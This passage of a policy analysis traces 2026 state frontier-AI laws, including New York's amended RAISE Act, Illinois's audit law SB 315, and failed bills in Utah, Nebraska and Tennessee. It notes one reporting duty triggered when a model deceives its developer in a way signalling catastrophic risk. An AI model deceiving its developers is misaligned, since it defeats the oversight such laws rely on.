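| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
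|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Every year | None | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty (first violation, then repeats) | 5%, then 15% of training compute costs | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
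| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Same | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Developers with the strictest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dedicated state office | None | None | In the Department of Financial Services |

The 72-hour deadline was the legislators' most visible gain, because SB 53 and Hochul's proposal both allowed 15 days. But it is worth less than it appears, because the signed law changed when some incidents must be reported. Under the passed bill, a developer that discovered a dangerous theft of its model's weights would have had three days to tell the state. The signed law does not require it to report the theft itself until someone is hurt. The main exception to this harm requirement is that a developer must report a model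 that deceives it in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press found that the change took only 12 lines copied from California's law, the same lines that Wiener had accepted in the last weeks before SB 53 passed.

The change in scope matters most for companies that spend heavily on training before they sell anything. Transformer cited Safe Superintelligence, the startup founded by AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, as an example. The amended law requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts about new models and report incidents, but the civil penalties clause in the New York State Senate's text of the amending bill names only large developers.

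The new office, which was not in the bill the legislature passed in June, is a more solid gain. It can issue regulations, must publish a yearly report from 2028, and will charge large developers for its running costs. Those developers must also register with the office and disclose their main owners.

### Who won

The table supports the claim that industry won on the law's content, which changed in two stages. Bores gave up audits in talks with developers before the legislature voted, much as Wiener had made concessions to Anthropic. Hochul then removed the release ban and most of the penalties by adopting text from SB 53, which companies had already weakened in Sacramento. The industry's lobbying over SB 53 in August and September thus helped it in New York too, without the companies having to draft anything new.

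The trade groups and investors had asked Hochul for a veto, however, and did not get one. Transformer's sources had considered a veto unlikely since October, largely because Newsom had signed SB 53. The California law also gave Hochul a weaker text to sign, and if the sources were right, it did more to secure her signature than Bores's fundraiser or anything the safety groups spent in New York.

One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill. The large developers already had to follow nearly the same rules in California, so copying them mainly let New York's attorney general enforce them too. The source feared that SB 53, intended as a minimum, would become the most that any state could require. But after the final deal, Bores said the additions proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The additions are modest, but they show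 that a state could adopt California's text and still tighten it.

The better defence of the compromise is that it gave other states a common template. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) emphasised that New York had harmonised its law with California's instead of adding to a patchwork of conflicting rules. That weakened one of the industry's main arguments against state laws, which Leading the Future had used in its advertisement. By June 2026, a draft federal bill closely followed the frameworks in the California and New York laws and in Illinois's SB 315, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The safety groups cannot take much credit for this template, since Hochul imposed it over the objections of the bill's supporters, and matching rules suit large developers too. Still, the compromise gave later legislators a tested text to which they could add stricter terms,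 as Illinois did in 2026 by restoring the audits that Bores had given up.

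## Illinois's SB 315 in 2026: audits became law

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act had both lost their audit requirements before the final votes. Most of the Illinois law copies those two, so the audit requirement is the safety side's main gain there. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill with the audits in it, which was help the safety side had lacked in the other states.

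### What the audits involve

From January 1, 2028, any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any failures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

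The law requires developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, so the auditor will mostly check whether a company did what its framework said. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which favours the law, calls this "relatively modest" because the auditor does not judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It also warns that some developers' existing frameworks are too vague to audit. One says only that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which would be true whether or not the company sought any.

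Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, and the definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as in California. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it also stops local governments from regulating AI themselves. Companies had reason to want that restriction.

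### The rival bills

Illinois legislators had started the year with two very different proposals. SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on February 4, according to PPC Land, would have protected developers from liability if their models caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if the model had helped someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. A developer would have lost this protection only by causing the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing this, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*.

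OpenAI supported SB 3444. Anthropic opposed it and backed SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators in other states write AI liability bills, told Munis that SB 3444's approach was "pretty indefensible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

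In mid-May, OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the liability protection and had been "silent" about it. The company also endorsed SB 315, a reworked version of SB 3261, according to a Transformer article quoted by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later described the company's blanket support for SB 3444 as an oversight. That explanation is hard to accept, because the liability protection was the most important part of the bill and Anthropic had publicly attacked it a month earlier.

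Nathan Calvin of Encode had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws, without audits. He told Politico that the company's earlier state lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", and that Illinois looked like a deliberate reset "after maybe realizing that some stuff was not working". Criticism of SB 3444 may have contributed to the reset. If so, the safety side influenced the outcome partly by making OpenAI's first choice embarrassing, which cost very little money.

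### Sixteen days in May

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a shell, a bill with almost no content that legislative leaders keep for later use. On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment containing the AI law, and both chambers had approved it by May 27. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records the votes.

| Date in 2026 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Senate Executive Committee | 13 | 0 |
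| May 20 | Senate Executive Committee, on a revised text | 13 | 0 |
| May 21 | Senate | 52 | 5 |
| May 26 | House Executive Committee | 12 | 0 |
| May 27 | House | 110 | 0 |

The speed favored the bill's supporters. Opponents of the RAISE Act had six months after its passage to lobby Governor Hochul, but Pritzker promised on the evening of the House vote to sign SB 315. The bill also had powerful supporters. The Senate president had filed the shell, and the House speaker, Emanuel Welch, briefly carried the bill before passing it to Representative Daniel Didech.

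The final list of 91 legislative sponsors includes the Republican leaders of both chambers, but it overstates the bill's early support. Only nine senators, one of them a Republican, had signed on before the Senate voted. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, added his name six days after that vote, and nearly all the House sponsors joined on the day of the House vote. Many of these late sponsors probably already knew the bill would pass when they signed on.

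### The Secure AI Project's contribution

The Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, was the most visible safety group in Illinois. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, testified in both chambers. He told senators that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The argument was well chosen because the industry could hardly dismiss its own test results as alarmism.

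The group also helped to revise the text. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, attributed the amendments of late May to requests and recommendations from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans. The amendments:

- clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how to protect companies' confidential information;
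- delayed some of the bill's duties from 2027 to 2028;
- added requirements to the safety framework;
- made large developers register with the state and pay fees;
- confirmed that private citizens could not sue under the law.

Schweikert does not say who made each request, but some are easy to guess. Curran had complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from working as an auditor, so the rules on auditors' qualifications answered a Republican objection. The emergency management agency probably requested the fees, which pay for its work running the law. The Secure AI Project and Anthropic both wanted a workable audit, and either could have supplied the technical wording.

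Wisor may have helped most by answering the claim that nobody could do the audits. He told WIRED, in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, that people broadly expected developers to be able to use the four largest accounting firms. Developers might also turn to smaller research organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Transluce. Didech gave almost the same answer when explaining why the House had kept the requirement, citing the international accounting firms and a growing number of "small boutique firms" (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

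This looks like a legislative subsidy. But Didech said he had discussed the question with the House's legal staff and that a working group of legislators had researched it, so they could have reached the same conclusion without Wisor. Illinois also has a fairly professional legislature, and the evidence on model bills suggests that outside help matters less in such states.

Encode's role is less clear. Calvin commented on the bill in the press, but the main news reports on its passage through the legislature do not mention the group. They also do not mention an Illinois poll like the one Encode and the Secure AI Project commissioned in Utah. WIRED referred only to polls showing that American voters wanted more AI regulation.

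### The industry's objections

The bill's opponents included TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network, and they focused on the audits. Industry groups at the House hearing mostly accepted the bill's goals, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues" this session* (2026). Much of this opposition would probably have disappeared if legislators had removed the audits.

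In its testimony, NetChoice (2026) asked the committee to do that, or at least to commission a study before imposing audits. It pointed out that the bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards existed for the safety of frontier models, and no body licensed the auditors. Developers would therefore face large penalties for failing to meet an undefined requirement.

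NetChoice was right that standards were missing, and the law does not say who should write them. But developers have until 2028, and checking whether a company followed its own written procedures is much easier than certifying that a model is safe. NetChoice's claim that the requirement was impossible to meet was also weakened by the fact that two of the companies that would have to comply had endorsed the bill.

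Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network argued that startups would have to spend scarce money on lawyers and lobbyists. This objection was weaker because the audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that AI companies were growing so quickly that $500 million was "not that much money". He also argued that audits would spoil the plan for three states to follow the same framework. By then, even some of the law's opponents preferred a copy of California's law to no common framework.

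At least one large developer that would have to undergo the audits helped fund an organisation that opposed them, so the industry did not split simply between large developers and startups. On the morning of the House vote, Chamber of Progress asked legislators to reject the bill. WIRED listed Google among the organisation's partners. Its partnership does not establish Google's own position on SB 315.

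### OpenAI's plan for matching state laws

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism". Because Congress can't agree on a law, the company encourages large states to pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard. He told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the question was "what kind" of regulation they would adopt (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, republished by Encode).

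Lehane modelled the plan on the technology industry's success with data privacy, where its lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates thought those laws heavily favored the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. SB 315 creates no right to sue either. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong safety rules this time, partly because regulation could reassure a public that was turning against AI.

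This strategy explains why OpenAI wanted a law in Illinois, but not fully why it accepted audits. Kudon was right that the audits made the three laws less alike. OpenAI may have decided that a law in a third state was worth accepting audits for, or that opposing them so soon after SB 3444 would look bad. In the second case, public pressure would have influenced the company as well as legislators.

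OpenAI continued to support audits after the bill passed. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed them among the main elements other states should copy. He also warned states against "policy creep" and wanted federal experts, not state officials, to carry out highly technical reviews. Forkast (2026) reported that in September the company endorsed two California bills, one requiring independent risk assessments and the other setting standards for AI auditors. The second bill addressed the gap that NetChoice had complained about in Illinois.

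OpenAI was also preparing to take the strategy further. That month it expanded its state policy team, and the new staff included a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

### Money in Illinois

Lobbying records show little about what either side spent. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by a group critical of corporate influence in government, found that OpenAI had reported more than $300,000 in lobbying in California for 2025–26 and nearly $140,000 in New York for 2025. In Illinois, the company had registered to lobby and hired a firm, Zephyr Government Strategies, but reported no spending. OpenAI presumably paid the firm, so its Illinois report is a poor guide to what it spent there.

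News coverage of the bill gives no figures for what the Secure AI Project or Encode spent in Illinois, and their known grants were not specific to the state. Nothing suggests that either group outspent the trade associations.

Election money is easier to trace. Meta gave $750,000 to start Making Our Tomorrow, a political committee for Illinois state races. The committee spent $340,000 on advertisements for four Democratic state House candidates. Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote* linked the spending to proposals on social media taxes, incentives for data centres and the algorithms that children see, but did not mention frontier AI. ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow* gives later totals of $2.8 million raised and $694,332 spent, which would have left the committee with about $2.1 million.

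None of the four candidates sponsored SB 315. Paul Kendrick, Adam Braun and Aja Kearney were not in the legislature. Jaime Andrade was, but so many sponsors joined at the last minute that Andrade's absence from the list means little. The primary was also in March, two months before the text of SB 315 appeared. Meta's spending therefore seems to have had no direct connection with the people who wrote or led the bill.

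Another industry committee, the cryptocurrency-funded Fairshake, spent nearly $2.5 million against State Representative La Shawn Ford's campaign for Congress (Fortune, 2026). Ford, who had supported state rules for both AI and cryptocurrency, won the primary anyway and became a sponsor of SB 315 in May. The House vote was unanimous, so there is little sign that worries about industry money held other legislators back, though Ford's win alone cannot show that they stopped worrying. There is also no evidence that they needed pro-safety election spending to feel secure.

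### Why the audits survived

The near-unanimous support helps explain why Illinois passed a frontier AI law, but it explains much less about why the law included audits. California's legislature also passed SB 53 by large margins, after the bill's audit requirement was removed. Illinois legislators might have voted just as readily for a version without audits.

The two companies' support is a better explanation. Bores said the industry had refused to accept audits in New York, but two leading developers accepted them in Illinois, which made it much harder for trade groups to call the requirement unworkable. Their support probably also made the bill easier for Republicans to back, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, suggested in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the "sudden change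 of heart" by a key voice, apparently OpenAI, had helped.

Pritzker's incentives also favored the bill. Lehane told Politico that Newsom and Hochul had been especially sensitive to the risk that their states would lose a share of the AI economy under a strict law. The leading developers are not based in Illinois, so Pritzker had less to lose. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty 2026) reports that at the signing he accused many national politicians of being "captive to special interests". A governor who wanted to set himself apart from those politicians had little reason to weaken the bill at the companies' request.

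The safety groups' expertise was probably the third most important factor. It helped legislators defend the audits and make them more workable, but the same groups could not keep audits in the California law when the companies and the governor were less willing. The expertise would deserve more credit if the Secure AI Project had put the audits into the bill. Anthropic could also have proposed them, since it supported SB 3261 early and says it was the first AI developer to support SB 315. In that case, the credit would go to a company with a commercial interest in the rules rather than to philanthropic funding.

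Drafts and correspondence could settle much of this. If the safety groups proposed the audits in February, before OpenAI changed its position, they set the terms that the company later accepted. If the audits first appeared in May, during talks with the developers, the companies' willingness looks more important. Records of OpenAI's private requests would also show whether it tried to remove the audits before endorsing the bill. Comparisons with other states are less useful for now. The Secure AI Project and Encode also campaigned for a bill in Utah that failed, but there they faced a Republican legislature and direct pressure from the White House.

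## Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee in 2026: similar bills in Republican states

In early 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project also campaigned for frontier AI bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, where Republicans hold most legislative seats. Republicans introduced all three bills, and each passed at least one committee without a vote against it, but none became law.

The groups ran nearly the same campaign in each state, so the bills help show what their methods can achieve in less friendly states. The biggest difference from California, New York and Illinois was the influence of the White House. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money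 from states with "onerous" ones. It also implied that the administration would spare laws protecting children. Democratic governors could ignore Trump's wishes with little political risk, but Republican legislators had to worry about defying the leader of their own party.

| | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Tennessee HB 1898 and SB 2171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead legislators | Doug Fiefia | Tanya Storer | Jason Zachary (House), Ken Yager (Senate) |
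| Committee votes | 8–0 | 7–0, after replacing the text | 7–0, 20–0 and 11–0 in the House |
| White House action | Opposed the bill outright | Pressed for changes | Suggested amendments |
| Furthest point | House floor, no final vote | Ready for floor debate | Passed the House 94–0 |
| End | Filed with failed bills, March 6 | Indefinitely postponed, April 17 | Died in the Senate, April |

### One campaign in three states

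The groups had lobbyists in place before the bills appeared. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, registered in Utah in October 2025, three months before Fiefia introduced HB 286. In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same firm within days of each other in early January, and Storer introduced LB 1083 on January 15. They also registered lobbyists early in Tennessee and again appear to have shared a firm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). The article presented the campaigns as a left-wing operation.

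The early registrations show that the groups were involved before the bills became public, but not who approached whom. A Secure AI Project spokesman told the Washington Examiner that much of the interest came from elected officials, as it had from Scott Wiener in California.

The two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March, not counting staff time. This is one of the few figures for what safety groups spent in one state while promoting one frontier AI bill. It equals about 5% of the grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the two groups in 2025, so a state campaign of this kind is well within their means. The groups ran several such campaigns at once, which they could probably afford.

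Nebraska also has the clearest evidence that a safety group helped write a bill. Doris told the banking committee that the Secure AI Project had worked with Storer, a fellow senator, child safety groups and religious organisations to develop LB 1083, according to the hearing transcript (Nebraska Legislature, 2026). Doris added that governments are not always the best place to write highly technical requirements. The committee's chair, Mike Jacobson, agreed that legislators "really need experts to advise them". This is a strong example of what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy.

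The text shows what the groups did with this opportunity. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) follows California's SB 53 closely. It has the same computing threshold, the same $500 million revenue threshold for the strictest duties, and the same exclusions for publicly available information and lawful federal activity that trade groups had requested in Sacramento. But it also restored several things Wiener had given up:

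- The attorney general could update the definitions of the developers the law covered.
- Developers had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt.
- Whistleblower protection covered a large developer's employees generally, not only those working on safety.

Industry lobbyists had no reason to put these provisions back, and a legislator new to the subject would have had trouble noticing that they were missing. Most likely, people who had worked on SB 53 used the Republican bills to restore them. They did not try to restore the audits. LB 1083 required developers to describe how they used outside assessors, but not to undergo an annual audit like the one Illinois later adopted.

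The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) used the same central term as Nebraska's bill, a "public safety and child protection plan", and the same computing and revenue thresholds. Given these similarities, a small staff could plausibly have supplied text to three legislatures in one winter.

### Adding child safety

The bills differed from SB 53 mainly in combining frontier AI rules with rules about children. Nebraska's bill would have required a company with at least $25 million in revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users to publish a plan for protecting minors and to report serious harm to minors. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* found the same combination in Utah, Tennessee and Illinois.

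The practical argument for it was that the models that might help someone build a weapon also power the chatbots teenagers use. It was also politically useful. Storer told the committee that Trump's order specifically left child safety to the states, and that LB 1083 was the kind of light-touch bill the order allowed.

Child safety also brought in conservative allies. Seven people besides Storer testified for LB 1083, including two members of Mothers Against Media Addiction, a paediatrician, and representatives of the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. The Catholic Conference's representative said it was taking part mainly because of the child protection rules. Only Doris discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons in any detail. Unlike the actors who backed SB 1047 and the parents who backed the RAISE Act, the Nebraska witnesses were backing a bill half of which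 addressed their own concerns.

The polls combined the two subjects as well. In Nebraska, 85% of 500 voters polled favoured requiring safety protocols for "critical risks and child safety", as Storer described it. In Tennessee, 88% of 503 likely voters polled supported a requirement to "manage critical risks and protect children", the Upper Cumberland Business Journal reported. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose protecting children, so neither result shows how many voters wanted rules on catastrophic risk alone. On a more informative question in the Nebraska poll, 61% worried more about the state regulating AI too little, and 19% about it regulating too much.

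In Utah and Tennessee, the groups used their polls to campaign directly to voters. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode's mass texts in Utah blamed opposition to HB 286 on "an unelected White House bureaucrat". In Tennessee, the two groups publicised their poll through an organisation they ran called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

Combining child safety rules with frontier rules had a drawback. The child safety rules were popular and easy to separate, so a legislator under pressure could drop the frontier rules and still claim to have done something about AI.

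### Utah: an "unfixable" bill

Fiefia was a promising ally because he had worked in sales at Google and, in his first year as a legislator, had passed a law requiring social media companies to let users move their data to rival services. Encode made its $10,000 donation to his state Senate campaign on January 14. He introduced HB 286 on January 20, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker.

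The donation probably did not change Fiefia's views, although the sequence looks bad. He was already interested in regulating technology companies, and the Secure AI Project had been registered to lobby in Utah since the autumn. In his launch announcement, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, he credited "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups" without naming them. The money is better seen as support for a sympathetic legislator's career, though it may also have encouraged him to spend more time on the bill.

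On January 27, a House committee approved a revised version of the bill 8–0, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Greg Curtis, the former House speaker, was lobbying for the Secure AI Project.

White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, a source told Axios (*Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker*). They offered no changes that would make it acceptable. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a memo. Its one-sentence argument, reproduced in the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), was that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The office gave no legal reason and did not mention the child safety provisions. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the administration of breaking its promise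 to leave such measures alone.

Days later, during the House debate, Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and the House never took a final vote. Speaker Mike Schultz said that legislators would keep studying the subject and that he understood the administration's concerns, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. On March 6, the last day of the session, the House filed HB 286 with the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The bill never left the House, though some later accounts have it failing in the Senate.

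Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. McKay was disappointed by the result and had a motive to blame Washington, but the order of events supports her claim. The committee had approved the bill unanimously, and the House's Republican leaders stopped it within days of the memo. It is less certain that the bill would otherwise have passed, since the votes of eight committee members are weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted.

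On March 3, 51 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to stop blocking state AI laws, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI policy. They called state laws consistent with conservative principles and said the administration seemed to want to prevent regulation of the technology industry, not just coordinate it. The nonprofit had organised the letter, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026), so the letter is evidence of advocates' organising ability as well as legislators' views.

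Few of the letter's 51 signatures came from the states where they mattered most. Two each came from Utah and Tennessee and none from Nebraska, compared with 13 from Ohio. Fiefia, Storer, Yager and Zachary did not sign, perhaps because they thought that criticising the president publicly would hurt their bills. The letter also came too late for Utah, whose session ended three days later.

### Nebraska: the same number, a different bill

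Nebraska has only one legislative chamber, so LB 1083 did not have to pass a second. Nobody testified against it on February 9, and the committee received 13 letters in favour and two against. The attorney general's office supported it. On February 19, Storer made it a priority bill, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Each Nebraska senator can choose only one priority bill per session, and it is debated before most others.

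The banking committee voted 7–0 in March to advance LB 1083, but only after replacing its entire text. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026), an amendment substituted a chatbot bill by another senator, Dave Murman. It removed the provisions on safety plans for frontier developers, reports of dangerous incidents and whistleblower protections. The groups' campaign had won the original bill a hearing and a priority designation, but the committee then used the bill to advance Murman's proposal.

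White House officials had pressed Nebraska legislators for changes, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed the bill in a March 18 letter to Storer (CCIA, 2026), six days before the amended version reached the floor calendar.

White House pressure explains the replacement for LB 1083 better than industry pressure does. Murman's proposal would have required companies to put users' well-being ahead of profit, kept minors away from chatbots with human-like features, and let people sue for up to $10,000 per incident, or more if their losses were greater. Companies usually fight hard against provisions that allow private lawsuits. At the same February hearing, Google and two business groups had supported a milder chatbot bill, LB 1185, and the business groups praised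 it for not allowing such suits. If companies had chosen the replacement, they would surely have chosen something closer to LB 1185. The White House had less reason to object to Murman's text, because it opposed frontier rules but tolerated child safety laws. The committee did not publish its reasons, though, and some members may have preferred Murman's approach.

The legislature killed the altered bill on April 17 by postponing it indefinitely. All 49 senators voted for a separate chatbot safety law, so they were willing to regulate AI companies, but not in the way the safety groups most wanted. Storer has since proposed a study of what the state should do about AI's risks to public safety, according to Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*.

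### Tennessee: amended for the White House, then stopped

Tennessee's version was the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. Deputy Speaker Zachary carried it in the House as HB 1898, and Yager carried the matching SB 2171 in the Senate. The House bill had 16 sponsors, 15 of them Republicans, and three House panels approved it in March with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026).

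This time the White House negotiated. At a Senate committee hearing on April 7, Yager said a phone call that morning had led to an amendment removing parts of the bill. The bill now regulated "only chatbots," Yager said, and no longer covered a company just for being a frontier developer. A week later, Doris told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the latest text incorporated its feedback. Doris presented this as a point in the bill's favour, so the Secure AI Project seems to have accepted the changes in the hope of passing something.

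It is hard to tell how much of the original bill survived. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) still described duties for frontier developers, which contradicts Yager's account. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists three more Senate amendments between April 10 and 14, so the text may have changed again after the hearing.

Despite the concessions, the Senate sent SB 2171 back to its commerce committee on April 15. The House passed HB 1898 by 94–0 the next day, but the Senate took no further vote on it. House members may have found it easier to support a popular bill once the Senate version had stalled. The *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, a state research agency, later confirmed that the bill did not pass. The legislature turned two other chatbot bills into studies and enacted only one chatbot bill, which bars chatbots from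 posing as mental health professionals.

Tennessee's is therefore the hardest of the three failures to blame entirely on the White House. No published record explains why the Senate sent the bill back. The administration may have wanted further cuts, senators may have disliked what remained, or they may have run out of time. The fate of the other chatbot bills suggests that Tennessee legislators were cautious about the whole subject.

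### How much of this was industry lobbying?

Trade associations opposed the bills, but mostly after the White House had intervened. NetChoice (2026) wrote to a Tennessee Senate committee on April 6, almost eight weeks after the Utah memo, and the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, a conservative group, followed on April 13. These letters cannot have caused the memo, although companies could have lobbied privately before it.

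NetChoice relied heavily on the administration's position. It warned that Tennessee might have to defend the law against the Justice Department, and argued that the executive order's exception for child safety did not extend to rules on catastrophic risk. This fairly identified the bill's weak point. NetChoice's economic argument, that a Nashville startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding would have to hire auditors, was much weaker because the bill covered only frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue and chatbot providers with at least $25 million.

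Industry may have had more influence in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that much of the technology industry wanted the federal government to take over AI regulation from the states. David Sacks, the White House adviser most associated with that policy, came from venture capital, the industry behind the public campaigns against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* linked the treatment of HB 286 to Sacks. None of this shows that a company asked the White House to stop the Utah bill. Sacks and Trump may have believed that state rules would slow American companies competing with China, and so needed no persuading.

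If industry money helped shape the administration's policy, comparisons of spending in Utah, Nebraska or Tennessee would not include it. A company could spend nothing in Utah and still benefit there from years of lobbying and political donations in Washington. Safety groups could have outspent their opponents in one of these states but been far behind in Washington, where the bill's fate may have been decided. Correspondence between companies and the White House before February 12 would be the best evidence of whether industry money influenced the policy.

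### What the campaigns could not overcome

Money and drafting were enough to get the bills written, introduced and heard. They also helped produce unanimous committee votes in Utah and Tennessee, although committee members can easily support a popular bill they expect someone else to stop. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Bloomberg Government that the people who got intimidated were those at a "choke point", such as a governor or a speaker. In Utah the choke point was the House majority leader. The groups had hired a former speaker as a lobbyist to help with this problem, but those connections mattered less than the president's goodwill.

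The White House's influence is consistent with the research on federal lobbying, but it is more surprising in the states, where the president has no veto. Its influence there seems to have come from party loyalty and the threat to broadband funding.

In Florida, the leading supporter of AI regulation was the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. His AI Bill of Rights passed the state Senate, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. Since DeSantis could not get the bill past a speaker from his own party, it is doubtful that another $50,000 or a better draft would have saved HB 286. The Florida bill's failure also makes it unlikely that the safety groups' liberal donors were the main reason the other bills failed.

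Republican states could still pass other kinds of AI laws. Texas enacted one in 2025 that restricts particular uses of AI, and its author told Bloomberg Government that it fitted the White House's approach. Nebraska's chatbot law is another example. The administration most strongly opposed rules for frontier developers, the safety groups' priority, and was less opposed to the child safety rules those groups had added to win support.

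After defying the White House, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary on June 23 by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In September, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, called for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection, two of the main ideas in HB 286, according to Gehrke's *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (2026). Cox wanted Congress to act, so this was not a promise to sign a state bill. Fiefia's win came too late to reassure the House leaders who had set his bill aside, and voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI. But Republicans considering a similar bill in 2027 will know that HB 286's best-known supporter won easily.

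## Pro-safety political committees in the 2026 elections

Committees that favoured AI regulation spent more on the 2026 congressional elections than the industry's largest political network did. Elections were the only part of the contest over AI laws where pro-safety spending came close to the industry's. But the money came too late to help pass California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, and very little of it can be traced to philanthropists through public records.

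Most of the documented spending went to candidates for Congress, who do not vote on state bills. Pro-safety spending could still affect those bills by making state legislators less afraid of industry spending, as the committees promised. "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," Brad Carson, a co-founder of the main pro-safety network, said in a press release that Axios quoted in June 2026.

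### The two networks and their donors

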